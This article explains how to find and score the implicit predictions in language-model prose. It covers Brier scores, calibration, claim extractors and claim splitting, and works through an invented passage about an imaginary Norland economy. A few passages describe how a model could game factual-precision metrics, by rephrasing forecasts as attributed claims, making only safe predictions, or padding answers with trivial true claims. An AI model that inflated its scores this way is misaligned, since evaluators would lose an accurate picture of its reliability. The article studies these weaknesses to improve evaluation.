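# Finding and scoring the predictions implied in long-form language model output

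## What an implicit prediction is and what it takes to score one

Large language models answer many questions in prose that often contains predictions. A model may write that a currency will keep falling, or that a treatment should work within weeks, without naming a date or giving a probability. To score such a prediction, someone has to turn it into a statement definite enough to compare with what later happened, decide how confident the text sounded, and measure how far off the prediction was. The methods come partly from forecast verification, which developed in meteorology, and partly from automated fact-checking, in which software splits a text into claims and looks each one up.

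The following passage, invented as a running example, is the sort of thing a model might write about the economy of an imaginary country:

> Now that Norland has abandoned its currency peg, the crown will probably keep falling through the spring. The central bank raised rates to 9% in January, and importers will suffer first. By summer the government, back in talks with the IMF, will be negotiating from a weak position.

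It holds six commitments, a commitment being anything a text asserts, presupposes or forecasts that could turn out true or false:

- (a) Norland has given up its peg, meaning its fixed exchange rate. This is a presupposed fact: the words "now that" treat it as already known.
- (b) The central bank raised rates to 9% in January. This is an asserted fact.
- (c) The crown will keep falling through the spring. This is a forecast, hedged with "probably".
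- (d) Importers will suffer first. This is a forecast too, but a vague one.
- (e) The government will be in talks with the International Monetary Fund by summer. This forecast sits in an aside, where it looks like background.
- (f) The government will negotiate "from weakness". This is a judgement, and it has no definite truth value until someone fixes what weakness would consist of.

A fact-checker could look up (a) and (b) today. The forecasts can only be checked later, and each is an implicit prediction, meaning a commitment about the future whose event, date or confidence the reader has to infer. In (c), the date and confidence are roughly stated, but the sentence doesn't specify which currency the crown is falling against or how large a fall would count. In (d), almost everything is missing. Importers might suffer through lower profits or through bankruptcies, and "first" can't be checked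 without knowing who else is expected to suffer later. The event in (e) is fairly clear, but the confidence isn't, because "will be" could express near-certainty or just be how people write about the future.

### Brier score, calibration and discrimination

Suppose someone has filled those gaps, so that each prediction has an event, a deadline and a probability. The usual measure is then the Brier score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for weather forecasts. Take the probability p, subtract the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average over all N predictions:

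B = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. If a reader puts (c) at 0.8 and (e) at 0.9, and the crown falls but the talks never start, the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.81, and the score is their mean, 0.425. The confident miss on (e) makes this worse than the 0.25 the reader would have scored by answering 0.5 to both.

Brier's original formula adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the value of the version above. His ten example forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on that same scale. It is hard to judge a score of 0.095 without a comparison like this.

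Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by shading their opinions. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. A forecaster whose belief is 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and a worse score of 0.30 from reporting 1.0. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The property protects less against shading when a reader has to infer p from the text, because different readers infer different probabilities.

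Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events occur. Of ten events that a forecaster puts at 0.8, about eight should happen. If only five do, the forecaster was overconfident, and if all ten do, the forecaster was underconfident.

Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not. Imagine three forecasters and ten events, of which five happen. Ana says 0.5 every time. Ben says 0.8 for five events, of which four happen, and 0.2 for the other five, of which one happens. Cleo says 0.6 for each event that happens and 0.4 for each that does not. Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless for telling which events will happen. Ben is also perfectly calibrated, and his forecasts partly separate the events. Cleo's forecasts separate the events perfectly, but her probabilities are much too close to 0.5.

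Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, use a standard decomposition that shows both qualities inside the Brier score:

B = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error

The outcome variance is the overall frequency of the event multiplied by one minus that frequency. The other two terms require grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Discrimination is the average squared distance between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, and calibration error is the average squared distance between each group's frequency and its stated probability. Both averages are weighted by group size.

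| Forecaster | Outcome variance | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Cleo | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Ben and Cleo get the same score for opposite reasons, so nobody could tell from the score alone what either of them should change. A good (low) score can also come from predicting easy events. The WMO's online guide to forecast verification, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but of little use. A model that fills its prose with safe predictions would likewise score well.

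### From a passage to a score

Computing a score is the last of several steps. An annotator, human or machine, first finds the commitments in the text, and coverage is the share of them that the annotator catches. Decomposition then splits the passage into single-sentence claims; a claim that the chosen method does not split further is an atomic claim. Decontextualization rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by changing "the government" to "the government of Norland". For a claim about the future, the annotator writes resolution criteria (the conditions, date and sources that decide whether it came true) and assigns an implied probability, the probability a reader would give the event based only on the text. Once the date has passed, someone settles the prediction by determining what happened, or annuls it if no fair answer exists, which removes it from the score.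 A checker looks up claims about the past or present, such as (a) and (b), and reports factual precision, the share of checked claims that are true. Annotators can disagree at any of these steps, so a score needs to be reported with some measure of their agreement.

Mandel and Barnes did much of this by hand, on reports that a strategic intelligence unit produced between 2005 and 2011. Coders marked every judgement in the reports as a forecast or not, and subject experts tracked the outcomes. The 1,514 forecasts in the main analysis were very good, with a Brier score of 0.074 (a variance of 0.240, minus discrimination of 0.182, plus a calibration error of 0.016).

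The unit made scoring easier by attaching numbers to most of its forecasts, as in "very unlikely [1/10]". Even so, about 20% of the numeric forecasts described events too loosely to judge clearly. Roughly 16% of all forecasts had no number, only words like "could" or "might". Where a forecast gave no deadline, Mandel and Barnes used the time frame of the report. They excluded the ambiguous and unnumbered cases from the main score, then tested the effect of including them. Giving the ambiguous outcomes partial values of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 raised the score to 0.090. Treating the unnumbered forecasts as fifty-fifty raised it to 0.097, about 30% worse than the main score. The analysts still score well, but a chatbot's answer may consist almost entirely of the kinds of sentences that Mandel and Barnes excluded.

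### Why forecasting research mostly avoids such text

Most research on forecasting with language models starts instead with a question written so that the answer can be scored. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), describes an event-forecasting task as a query that specifies the event, the rule for settling it, the date and the form of the answer. The survey includes only systems whose predictions can be checked against outcomes with an explicit scoring rule, and it excludes narrative commentary that offers nothing to score. The Norland passage would fall outside its scope.

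Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) come closer to ordinary language in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They trained a model on questions with no fixed list of answers, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Each question comes with resolution criteria (here, an official announcement from parliament, giving the full name). The model replies with a short answer and a probability, which they grade with an adapted Brier score. They leave out longer forecasts, "as it is unclear how to grade these".

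Their own figures suggest this caution is reasonable. They had one language model write questions from about 248,000 news articles that already reported the outcomes, and a second model check the results. Of about 745,000 candidate questions, 60% failed the check, most often because the article did not settle the question unambiguously. Only 7% survived all the filters, though some of the later filters had other purposes, such as keeping one question per article. So the question writer failed more often than not, even though it could pick any event in the article and see the answer. Someone working from the Norland passage has to use whatever events it contains and does not know the answers.

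When a system produces both prose and a probability, evaluators usually score the probability and ignore the prose. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasting agents (models that search the web and reason in several steps) that list evidence, weigh it in words and then give a probability without showing how they derived it. The paper's method relies less on the words by having the agent start with a probability from a quantitative model and multiply the odds by an explicit factor for each further piece of evidence. On questions from the prediction market Polymarket, this improved the Brier score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 0.134 to 0.123.

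For someone who only wants a good forecast, asking a model for a probability is probably easier than scoring its prose. But a requested probability is a different output from the answer a user reads, and the two may not be equally good. As one sign of this, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models predicted better when asked directly than when asked to forecast through a narrative script. The ranking of the models also changed, but that is weak evidence, because on the narrative version the median scores of GPT-4.1 (0.184) and o3 (0.199) differed by less than their standard errors of about 0.02 each.

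A few researchers have graded longer forecasts, but only incompletely. In *OpenEP*, Guan, Peng and colleagues (2024) let models answer in free text and had a language model grade the answers on qualities such as accuracy and specificity. An answer counted as accurate if it matched at least one aspect of what happened, so a model could list many possibilities without lowering its accuracy grade. The grading also did not use probabilities.

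*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou et al., 2026) scores predictions in long AI-written reports on company shares, but only the explicit ones: revenue and earnings figures, target prices, and recommendations to buy or sell. After three months, the target prices from all four AI systems were too high, by an average of 10% for the best system and 34% for the worst, compared with 8% for professional analysts at one firm. The benchmark checks the other claims in the reports against the sources they cite. A sentence such as "margins should recover next year" would pass that check if the cited page contained it, even if margins did not recover.

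### Why the prose still matters

Most people encounter a model's view of the future in prose. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about four in ten use chatbots to search for information and 13% use them to get news. Anthropic found that 76% of the conversations in which people asked its model Claude for guidance concerned health, careers, relationships or personal finance. Advice in these areas relies on forecasts that may never be stated. For example, a recommendation to take a job assumes that the employer will still exist in two years.

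The evidence on whether people act on what they read is mixed. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 UK residents. Of those who had talked to GPT-4o about a personal problem for 20 minutes, 75.6% said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice. So did 59.5% of a control group that had chatted about hobbies, which suggests that people readily say yes to this question, so the 16-point gap is a better guide to the effect of the advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, talking to a model brought the choices of people with opposite initial leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together.

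Other findings suggest that AI advice has less influence. A Gallup survey found that 70% of respondents do not trust financial advice from AI (Morga, *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, Associated Press, 2026). In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbot as more convincing than the human adviser, but donated about the same in all three groups. These studies measured the effect of advice or conversation as a whole, not whether readers pick up a forecast that the text only implies. The claim that implied predictions affect decisions is therefore still an inference from how people treat advice in general.

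## Finding the commitments in a text

Before anyone can score a passage, an annotator has to decide which parts of it commit the writer to something. A simple test is whether the writer would be wrong if a statement turned out to be false. For example, a writer who puts Norland's interest rate at 9% is wrong if the rate is 8%, but asking how low the crown can go doesn't commit the writer to an answer. The annotator applies the test to each part of a sentence separately, because a clause or an aside can contain its own commitment.

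### Hard cases

Presuppositions are easy to overlook because they are not a sentence's main point. An annotator can find them by negating the sentence and checking which assumptions remain. For example, "The crown will not keep falling now that Norland has abandoned its peg" still presupposes that the peg has ended. Some presuppositions are forecasts, as in "When the next devaluation comes, importers will need dollars," which presupposes that another devaluation is coming.

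A conditional such as "if the talks fail, the crown will lose another tenth of its value" commits the writer to a link between two events, but not to either event. An annotator who splits it into two claims records forecasts the writer didn't make. Annotators therefore have to keep it as one claim and score it only if the talks fail.

A prediction about the order of two events, such as "the bank will cut rates before the crown recovers," doesn't need a date because whichever event comes first settles it. The annotator still has to decide what to do if neither occurs. A negative prediction such as "the peg won't return this year" can be proved false on any day of the year but confirmed only when the year is over. Negative predictions are also easy to miss because they describe the absence of an event.

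"Most analysts expect a recovery by autumn" commits the writer to a claim about what analysts expect. Whether it also commits the writer to the recovery depends on the context. If the text gives no other view and then recommends holding crowns, most readers will take the forecast as the writer's own. It is safest to record both claims and mark the forecast as attributed.

Hypotheticals describe events that nobody can check. "Had Norland kept the peg, its reserves would have run out by March" contains no forecast, though it presupposes that Norland gave up the peg. Fiction normally commits its author to nothing about the real world, but the wording alone may not show that a text is fiction. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario "What 2026 Looks Like" reads like a history of the following years, written in the present tense. Kokotajlo meant it as a realistic guess, and an annotator who knows that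 will find dozens of predictions in it.

Some advice makes sense only if a forecast holds, even though the advice itself is neither true nor false. "Change your savings into dollars now" suggests that the crown will fall further. An annotator can write that forecast out, but should mark it as inferred, because the adviser may only be guarding against a risk, as when someone recommends fire insurance without predicting a fire.

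Annotators need written rules for such cases before they start. In *Decoding Market Emotions in Cryptocurrency Tweets via Predictive Statement Classification* (2026), for example, annotators ignored questions unless the author clearly implied an answer, and ignored sarcasm unless it mentioned a future outcome. They marked 1,116 of 3,116 tweets as predictive. If a tweet held several predictions, they labelled only the dominant one. That rule is reasonable for tweets, but in a long answer it would discard most of the predictions.

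### Classifiers of forward-looking sentences

Researchers in finance train classifiers to find statements about the future in company reports. They fine-tune a small language model on a few thousand hand-labeled sentences, and the model then labels each sentence of any new text.

Guo, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Financial Expert?*, tested how well models could label 3,500 sentences from the annual reports of US companies as specific forward-looking statements, non-specific forward-looking statements, or neither. A sentence like "we expect sales to grow 5% next year" would be specific, and one like "we are confident about our prospects" would be non-specific. FinBERT, a small model trained on financial text, labeled 88.2% of sentences correctly after fine-tuning. Given only instructions, GPT-4 got 56.5% right and ChatGPT 65.2%. Giving ChatGPT one example of each label changed little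 (67.3% with random examples, 63.6% with similar ones). These models are from 2023, and current ones would probably do better, but the gap suggests that the boundary between specific and non-specific is partly a convention, which a model learns more easily from thousands of labeled sentences than from a sentence of instructions.

An older design relies on grammar. García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Detection of Relevant Information, Predictions and Forecasts in Financial News*, built a pipeline with these steps:

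1. Split the article wherever the vocabulary changes, which usually means a new subtopic.
2. Replace pronouns and other references with the name of the asset they stand for.
3. Replace names, numbers and dates with general tags.
4. Use a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, to set aside background text.
5. Count the past, present and future verbs attached to each asset, and feed the counts to a classifier along with the words themselves.

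On 600 sentences, the classifier reached 80.2% precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and 80.4% recall (the share of what it should flag that it does flag). Verb tense is a useful but imperfect clue. An example article used by García-Méndez and colleagues describes Verizon's stock as worth at least 55% more than its price. A reader will probably take that as a forecast that the price will rise, although the verb is in the present tense.

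Cue words have similar limits. *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research* (2026) describes a pipeline for finding the plans that scientists announce at the end of their papers. The pipeline flags sentences containing words such as "will" or "we plan to", trains a classifier partly on those sentences, and has a large language model annotate the results. It collected 72,070 items from 23,113 papers. Because many of the training examples were found using cue words, the classifier may overlook plans in unusual wording.

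All these classifiers work on whole sentences or longer segments. A flag on "the central bank raised rates to 9% in January, and importers will suffer first" shows that the sentence contains a forecast, but someone still has to extract it.

### Claim extractors built for fact-checking

Claim extractors pull claims out of a text, but they were designed to find facts. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) built VeriScore in response to earlier tools that turned everything in a text into claims, including "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as describing a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it.

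VeriScore uses a language model to extract claims from one sentence at a time. The prompt also includes up to three sentences before it and one after, plus the user's question if there is one, so that the model can replace "it" or "the bank" with a name. The instructions exclude stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions, suggestions and advice. The program then searches Google for each claim, and a model judges whether the results support it. The final score combines factual precision with a measure of whether the answer contains enough supported claims.

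Three raters compared VeriScore's claim lists with those of SAFE, an earlier extractor, on 120 texts and preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements. Song and colleagues had asked them to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, so the result shows that VeriScore filters as intended, but not that the filter suits other purposes. The filter is strict enough that VeriScore found only 0.03 claims per sentence in creative stories, compared with 2.31 in continuations of non-fiction books.

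VeriScore's written rules don't mention forecasts. They probably exclude hedged forecasts as hypotheticals or opinions, and may or may not exclude those stated with a plain "will". If a forecast is included, the search is unlikely to find support for it before the event, and VeriScore counts every unsupported claim as a failure. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version, keeps the restriction to verifiable claims, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure. A model can therefore score well on such measures whether its forecasts are good or bad.

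Claimify, from Microsoft Research, is more careful about ambiguity. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe three stages, each of which uses a language model:

1. Selection. The model sees a sentence with five sentences on either side. It discards the sentence, keeps it, or rewrites it to leave only the verifiable part. It does this three times, and the sentence passes if at least two attempts find something verifiable.
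2. Disambiguation. The model looks for words with an unclear reference and for grammar that allows two readings. If a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning, it writes that meaning out. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence.
3. Extraction. The model splits what is left into claims that make sense alone, with inferred context in square brackets.

Forecasts can be lost at either of the first two stages, selection and disambiguation. Selection discards "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as speculation. It also cuts the forecast that some organisms "may not survive much longer" from a sentence, but keeps the claim that human activity threatens them. Disambiguation drops a sentence that cites CNN and suggests that solar power could dominate the US grid "as early as 10 years from now", because the model cannot determine when "now" is or whether the forecast is CNN's or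 the writer's.

The instructions keep attributed forecasts, such as "some economists anticipate the new regulation will immediately double production costs", unchanged. A fact-checker would then check whether some economists do anticipate this, not whether costs doubled. A model could therefore turn a risky forecast into a claim that is almost always true by rephrasing "costs will double" as "some economists expect costs to double".

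Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Three annotators labelled the answers' 6,490 sentences and found a factual claim in 63% of them. All three labelled the 18 practice answers, and two of them independently labelled each of the other 378. One of the test's three parts measured entailment, which is whether a claim follows from the source text. With GPT-4o, 99.0% of Claimify's claims did, compared with 99.2% of VeriScore's. Another part measured decontextualization, which is whether restoring omitted context changes the result of a fact-check. Claimify had a good outcome for about 80.5% of claims, compared with 78–79% for the other extractors.

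Coverage was the most original part of Metropolitansky and Larson's evaluation. Earlier tests mostly checked whether an extractor detected that a sentence contained a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson had a model break each sentence into elements, label each element verifiable or not, and check whether the extracted claims covered it. Their example is "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes." An extractor that returns "the American flag is iconic" and "the American flag has numerous stars and stripes" has detected that the sentence contains facts, but it has missed both numbers and included an opinion. A verifiable element counts as covered even if the claims only imply it, while an unverifiable one counts as an error only if a claim states it outright. In a manual check of 80 sentences, they accepted the elements for 95% of the sentences and 97% of the coverage labels they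 reviewed.

The earlier extractors SAFE and DnD have no instructions for sentences without factual claims. Macro F1 combines precision and recall, and gives equal weight to verifiable and unverifiable elements.

| Extractor | Verifiable elements covered | Unverifiable elements left out | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 87.6% | 88.8% | 83.7% |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 96.9% | 62.5% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 26.2% | 57.3% |
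| DnD | 92.2% | 19.5% | 56.2% |

Claimify is clearly the best of the four for fact-checking with GPT-4o, but it leads VeriScore by only 0.1 percentage points in macro F1 with Mistral Large (74.9% against 74.8%) and DeepSeek-V3 (76.7% against 76.6%).

These percentages don't measure coverage of commitments as defined here. The annotators' guidelines counted speculation about the future as unverifiable, so an extractor gets credit for dropping a forecast. For someone looking for forecasts, the middle column may even rank the extractors backwards. DnD and SAFE keep most of the unverifiable material, which includes forecasts, opinions and advice. They could serve as a first pass if a person or model then filters out the large amount of irrelevant material.

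### Asking a model for predictions, then asking again

The most direct method is to ask a language model for the predictions in a text, show it the list, and ask what it missed. Jonny Spicer, of the organisation Sage, wrote two prompts for this and posted them on GitHub as jonnyspicer. In the first pass, the model turns each forecast about AI into a clear statement with a year for checking it, using its "best judgment" if the text gives no date. In the second, the model receives the existing list and looks for more predictions, especially implicit, conditional, comparative and negative ones. The second prompt excludes statements that are too vague ("AI will continue to improve"), descriptions of the present, and opinions. It also mentions a confidence level for each prediction, but the output format has room only for the statement and the year, so anyone who wants a Brier score would have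 to add a field for the wording that shows confidence.

Spicer ran two tests in early 2025. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes the first, which used a simpler, single prompt. Arb Research had already had people collect and grade old predictions by three science fiction writers. Spicer gave OpenAI's o1 one of the sources, a newspaper article by Isaac Asimov in which human readers had found 14 predictions. The model returned 15, but some matched the same human prediction, so together they covered ten of the 14. The model found nothing outside the human list.

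The four it missed were that fertility would move towards replacement level, that governments would adopt active policies against high fertility, that there would be a space station, and that people would return to the moon "in force". Spicer suspected that the model had left out the two on fertility because the prompt asked only for predictions related to technology, and had merged the two on space into others. The model also graded the predictions as right, ambiguous or wrong, using Arb's scale of 2, 1 and 0. Seven of the ten matched predictions got the same grade Arb had given, after Spicer adjusted the prompt a few times to bring the grades closer.

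In repeated runs on the same article, GPT-4o returned between 6 and 17 predictions, even with settings that should make its output repeatable. o1 returned between 12 and 17. The published comparison uses one run that Spicer considered representative.

The second test used the two-pass prompts with o3-mini on "What 2026 Looks Like". Spicer went through the sections for 2022 to 2024 by hand and counted 33 predictions, of which 19 were correct, 8 ambiguous or partly correct, and 6 wrong. (The yearly totals in the results table add up to 35.) The model returned 29 predictions, and Spicer judged 23 of them valid, a precision of 79%. Spicer had overlooked two of the 23. If the other 21 each match a different prediction on Spicer's list, recall was about 64%.

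Both of Spicer's own omissions were in asides. One was a bracketed remark in the 2024 section that the first major use of AI persuasion had been to reduce vaccine hesitancy in 2022. The other was in an editing note containing the words "I predict".

The model made three kinds of error. It merged separate predictions, for example combining the size, cost and training time of the largest models into one statement. It invented dates, such as a deadline of 2030 for a development that the scenario placed in 2024, perhaps partly because it had been told to guess a year when none was given. It also left predictions out. The three examples Spicer lists all concern things that don't work well or don't happen, such as AIs not deceiving humans in clever ways, even though the second prompt had specifically requested negative predictions and predictions about limitations.

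Spicer then had o3-mini grade the predictions for 2022 and 2023, without web access. Its correctness grades differed from Spicer's by 0.75 on average, on a scale from 0 to 2. It did worse than a grader that marked all 19 predictions for those years as correct, which would have been off by only 0.47, according to the yearly counts in the table. Its difficulty ratings differed from Spicer's by 0.83, on a scale from 1 to 5. The model also graded a prediction about 2030 as if the outcome were known.

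Neither test reliably measures how well the method works. The first-pass prompt used the scenario's own 2023 section as its worked example, so the model had help with part of that test. Both texts also consist entirely of forecasts, and Spicer's main doubt after the Asimov test was whether the approach would work on implicit predictions. Models have improved a great deal since, so the kinds of error are probably more informative than the error rates. A later project extracted predictions from the All-In podcast and had GPT-5.1 and Grok-4.1 grade them. The two models agreed on 89% of right-or-wrong grades, which measures how consistently they graded the predictions but not how well the project found them.

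### Auditing a detector

Anyone who uses a detector on a new kind of text should measure its errors on that text. In the basic procedure, at least two people list the commitments in a random sample of passages, without seeing the detector's output, and settle their differences. They then match the agreed list against the detector's and compute precision and recall. It helps to report recall separately for negatives, conditionals, asides and the other hard types, because a detector can have high overall recall and still miss every negative.

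Recall measured on a small sample is very uncertain. In the Asimov test, 10 matches out of 14 give a recall of 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 88%.

How the sample is drawn also affects the measured recall. *Detecting Future-related Contexts of Entity Mentions* (2025) describes a classifier that marked 9,540 sentences as future-related and 17,331 as not. Two annotators then checked 2,000 sentences, half from each group. As a made-up example, suppose they had found that 90% of the flagged sentences and 10% of the unflagged ones were about the future. The classifier would then have caught 900 of the 1,000 future-related sentences in the sample, a recall of 90%. But in the full set, the unflagged group is nearly twice as large as the flagged one. At the same rates, the classifier would have caught about 8,590 future-related sentences there and missed about 1,730, a recall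 of 83%.

Human lists are also incomplete, as Spicer's omissions show, so an auditor should judge each extra item from the detector on its merits before counting it as an error.

Finally, the auditor should run the detector several times and report the range. How to combine the runs depends on the goal. If a model detects an aside in 40% of runs, independently each time, then keeping whatever appears in at least two of three runs, as Claimify does when it selects sentences, would catch the aside 35% of the time. Keeping whatever appears in any of the three would catch it 78% of the time, but would leave more false finds to remove by hand.

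### The Norland passage

The table shows how each detector would probably treat the six commitments from the Norland passage, based on the detector's rules rather than an actual run. It assumes that someone has rewritten Spicer's prompts to cover economics instead of AI.

| Commitment | Sentence classifier | Claimify or VeriScore | Two-pass prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Norland has given up its peg | Not a target | Keeps it | Leaves it out as a present fact |
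| (b) The bank raised rates to 9% | Not a target | Keeps it | Leaves it out as a past fact |
| (c) The crown will keep falling | Flags the sentence | Drops it as speculation | Finds it |
| (d) Importers will suffer first | Flags the sentence | Drops it as speculation | Drops it as too vague, or invents details |
| (e) The government will be in IMF talks by summer | Flags the sentence, but not the aside | Drops it, or turns it into a present fact | Misses it at first, or merges it with (f) |
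| (f) It will negotiate from weakness | Flags the sentence | Drops it as interpretation | Drops it as too vague, or merges it with (e) |

The classifier would flag all three sentences because each contains "will", so it would save the annotator no work on this passage. A claim extractor and a two-pass prompt complement each other well, and together they should catch (a), (b) and (c).

Commitment (e) is the most likely to be misread or lost, even though its event is fairly clear. Claimify might turn "back in talks with the IMF" into a claim that the government is in talks now. A fact-checker could then mark the claim false in March, even though the passage only commits the writer to talks by summer. The two-pass prompt might return a single prediction that the government will negotiate with the IMF from a weak position. The word "weak" would make that prediction hard to settle, and an annotator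 might discard it, along with the prediction of talks it contains.

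## Choosing how finely to split a passage

Splitting a merged prediction, such as (e) and (f) in the Norland passage, lets a scorer keep the clear part. But splitting can also separate a forecast from its condition, or produce so many minor true claims that one serious error barely changes the score.

Take the second sentence of the passage: "The central bank raised rates to 9% in January, and importers will suffer first." An annotator can work through it in four steps:

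1. Cut the sentence where both sides could be true or false on their own. This gives "The central bank raised rates to 9% in January" and "Importers will suffer first".
2. Decide whether to cut further. The claim about rates could stay whole, or become separate claims about the increase, its date and the new rate.
3. Decontextualize. "The central bank" becomes "Norland's central bank", "January" gets a year, and "first" becomes something like "before other groups in Norland".
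4. Compare the claims with the original, and remove any that repeat another claim or that the sentence doesn't support.

Step 2 has no natural stopping point. Suppose the bank did raise rates in January, but to 8.5%. The same sentence, with the same error, can then get any of these scores:

| Claims | True claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| "raised rates in January"; "raised rates to 9%" | 1 of 2 | 50% |
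| "raised rates"; "in January"; "to 9%" | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| The same three, plus "Norland has a central bank" | 3 of 4 | 75% |

The effect carries over to whole answers. If sentence i yields nᵢ claims, of which sᵢ are true, the factual precision of an answer with m sentences is

P = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Each sentence therefore counts in proportion to the number of claims the splitter extracts from it. An answer containing the false sentence about rates and one true sentence scores 1/2 if neither is split. If the splitter extracts three claims from the false sentence and six from the true one, the answer scores 8/9.

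### How FActScore and SAFE count facts

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) made this kind of scoring popular with *FActScore*. They defined an atomic fact as "a short sentence conveying one piece of information", and had three AI systems write biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT split each biography into facts and human annotators corrected the split. Other annotators then compared each fact with Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Where two people labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on which system wrote them.

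ChatGPT's biographies averaged 34.7 facts, or 4.4 per sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Scoring whole sentences would have meant counting every mixed sentence as wrong or adding a vague "partly right" label. Factual precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the score: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these roughly satisfy the assumptions. Forecasts don't, because no source can yet show whether they are correct.

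FActScore also rewards models for saying little. Wei and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers, and SAFE, a program that scores the answers. One part of LongFact covers 38 topics, according to *FactAlign* (2024). SAFE splits an answer into single facts, decontextualizes them, and checks each one as VeriScore later did, with a Google search and a language model as judge. The final measure, F1@K, combines precision with a kind of recall. If an answer has N claims, of which S are supported, then

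P = S/N, R = min(S/K, 1), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

where K is the number of supported facts that a reader would want. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, at 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5%, because its answers contained fewer facts. GPT-4 Turbo led with 95.0%, though its score fell to 66.4% when K rose to 178.

F1@K is even more sensitive to the splitter than precision is. Suppose one splitter finds 50 claims in an answer, 40 of them supported, and a finer one finds 100 claims in the same answer, 80 of them supported. Precision is 80% with both splitters, but F1@64 rises from 70% to 89%.

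### What changes when only the splitter changes

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by changing only the splitter, keeping the fact-checking method and the text (500 biographies from each of 12 language models) the same. The table shows five of their seven set-ups, averaged over the 12 models. The last column gives the precision after they removed claims that the original sentence didn't support.

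| Splitter | Claims per biography | Claims the sentence supports | Factual precision | Precision after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from the WiCE dataset | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% | 37.2% |
| Prompt with a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% | 37.0% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% | 38.0% |
| Grammar rules (PredPatt) | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% | 27.6% |
| Wanner and colleagues' own prompt | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% | 35.6% |

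The grammar-based splitter caused most of the problems. For example, it turned "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil". It also changed the ranking of the models. GPT-4 came first with FActScore's prompt but third with the grammar-based splitter, behind ChatGPT and the much weaker Alpaca 65B.

The other splitters differed less in precision than in the number of claims they produced. The prompts that produced the fewest and the most claims gave the same average precision, 33.0%. So finer splitting doesn't consistently raise or lower the score, at least for biographies by models from 2023. The effect depends on whether the extra claims come from the true or the false parts of the text.

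Wanner and colleagues also proposed a measure of splitting quality, DecompScore, which is the average number of claims per passage that the original sentence supports. It penalises invented claims, but it also rewards splitting as finely as possible, so it can't be used to decide where to stop. One sentence in their data gives the date and place of Alfred Hitchcock's death and praises his films. The WiCE prompt produced five claims from it and their own prompt produced eight. When the researchers split it by hand, they got 15, with separate claims for the day, month and year.

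People and models also split ordinary sentences differently. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of those. The examples in a prompt seem to matter more than its instructions. Two of the splitters that Wanner and colleagues tested had different instructions but the same examples and produced very similar claims.

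### Repetition and filler

A model can raise its factual precision by repeating itself or stating the obvious. If the sentence about rates scores 2 out of 3, adding seven claims like "Norland is a country" brings the score to 9 out of 10. *Core* (2024) describes a filter against this that counts only informative, unique claims.

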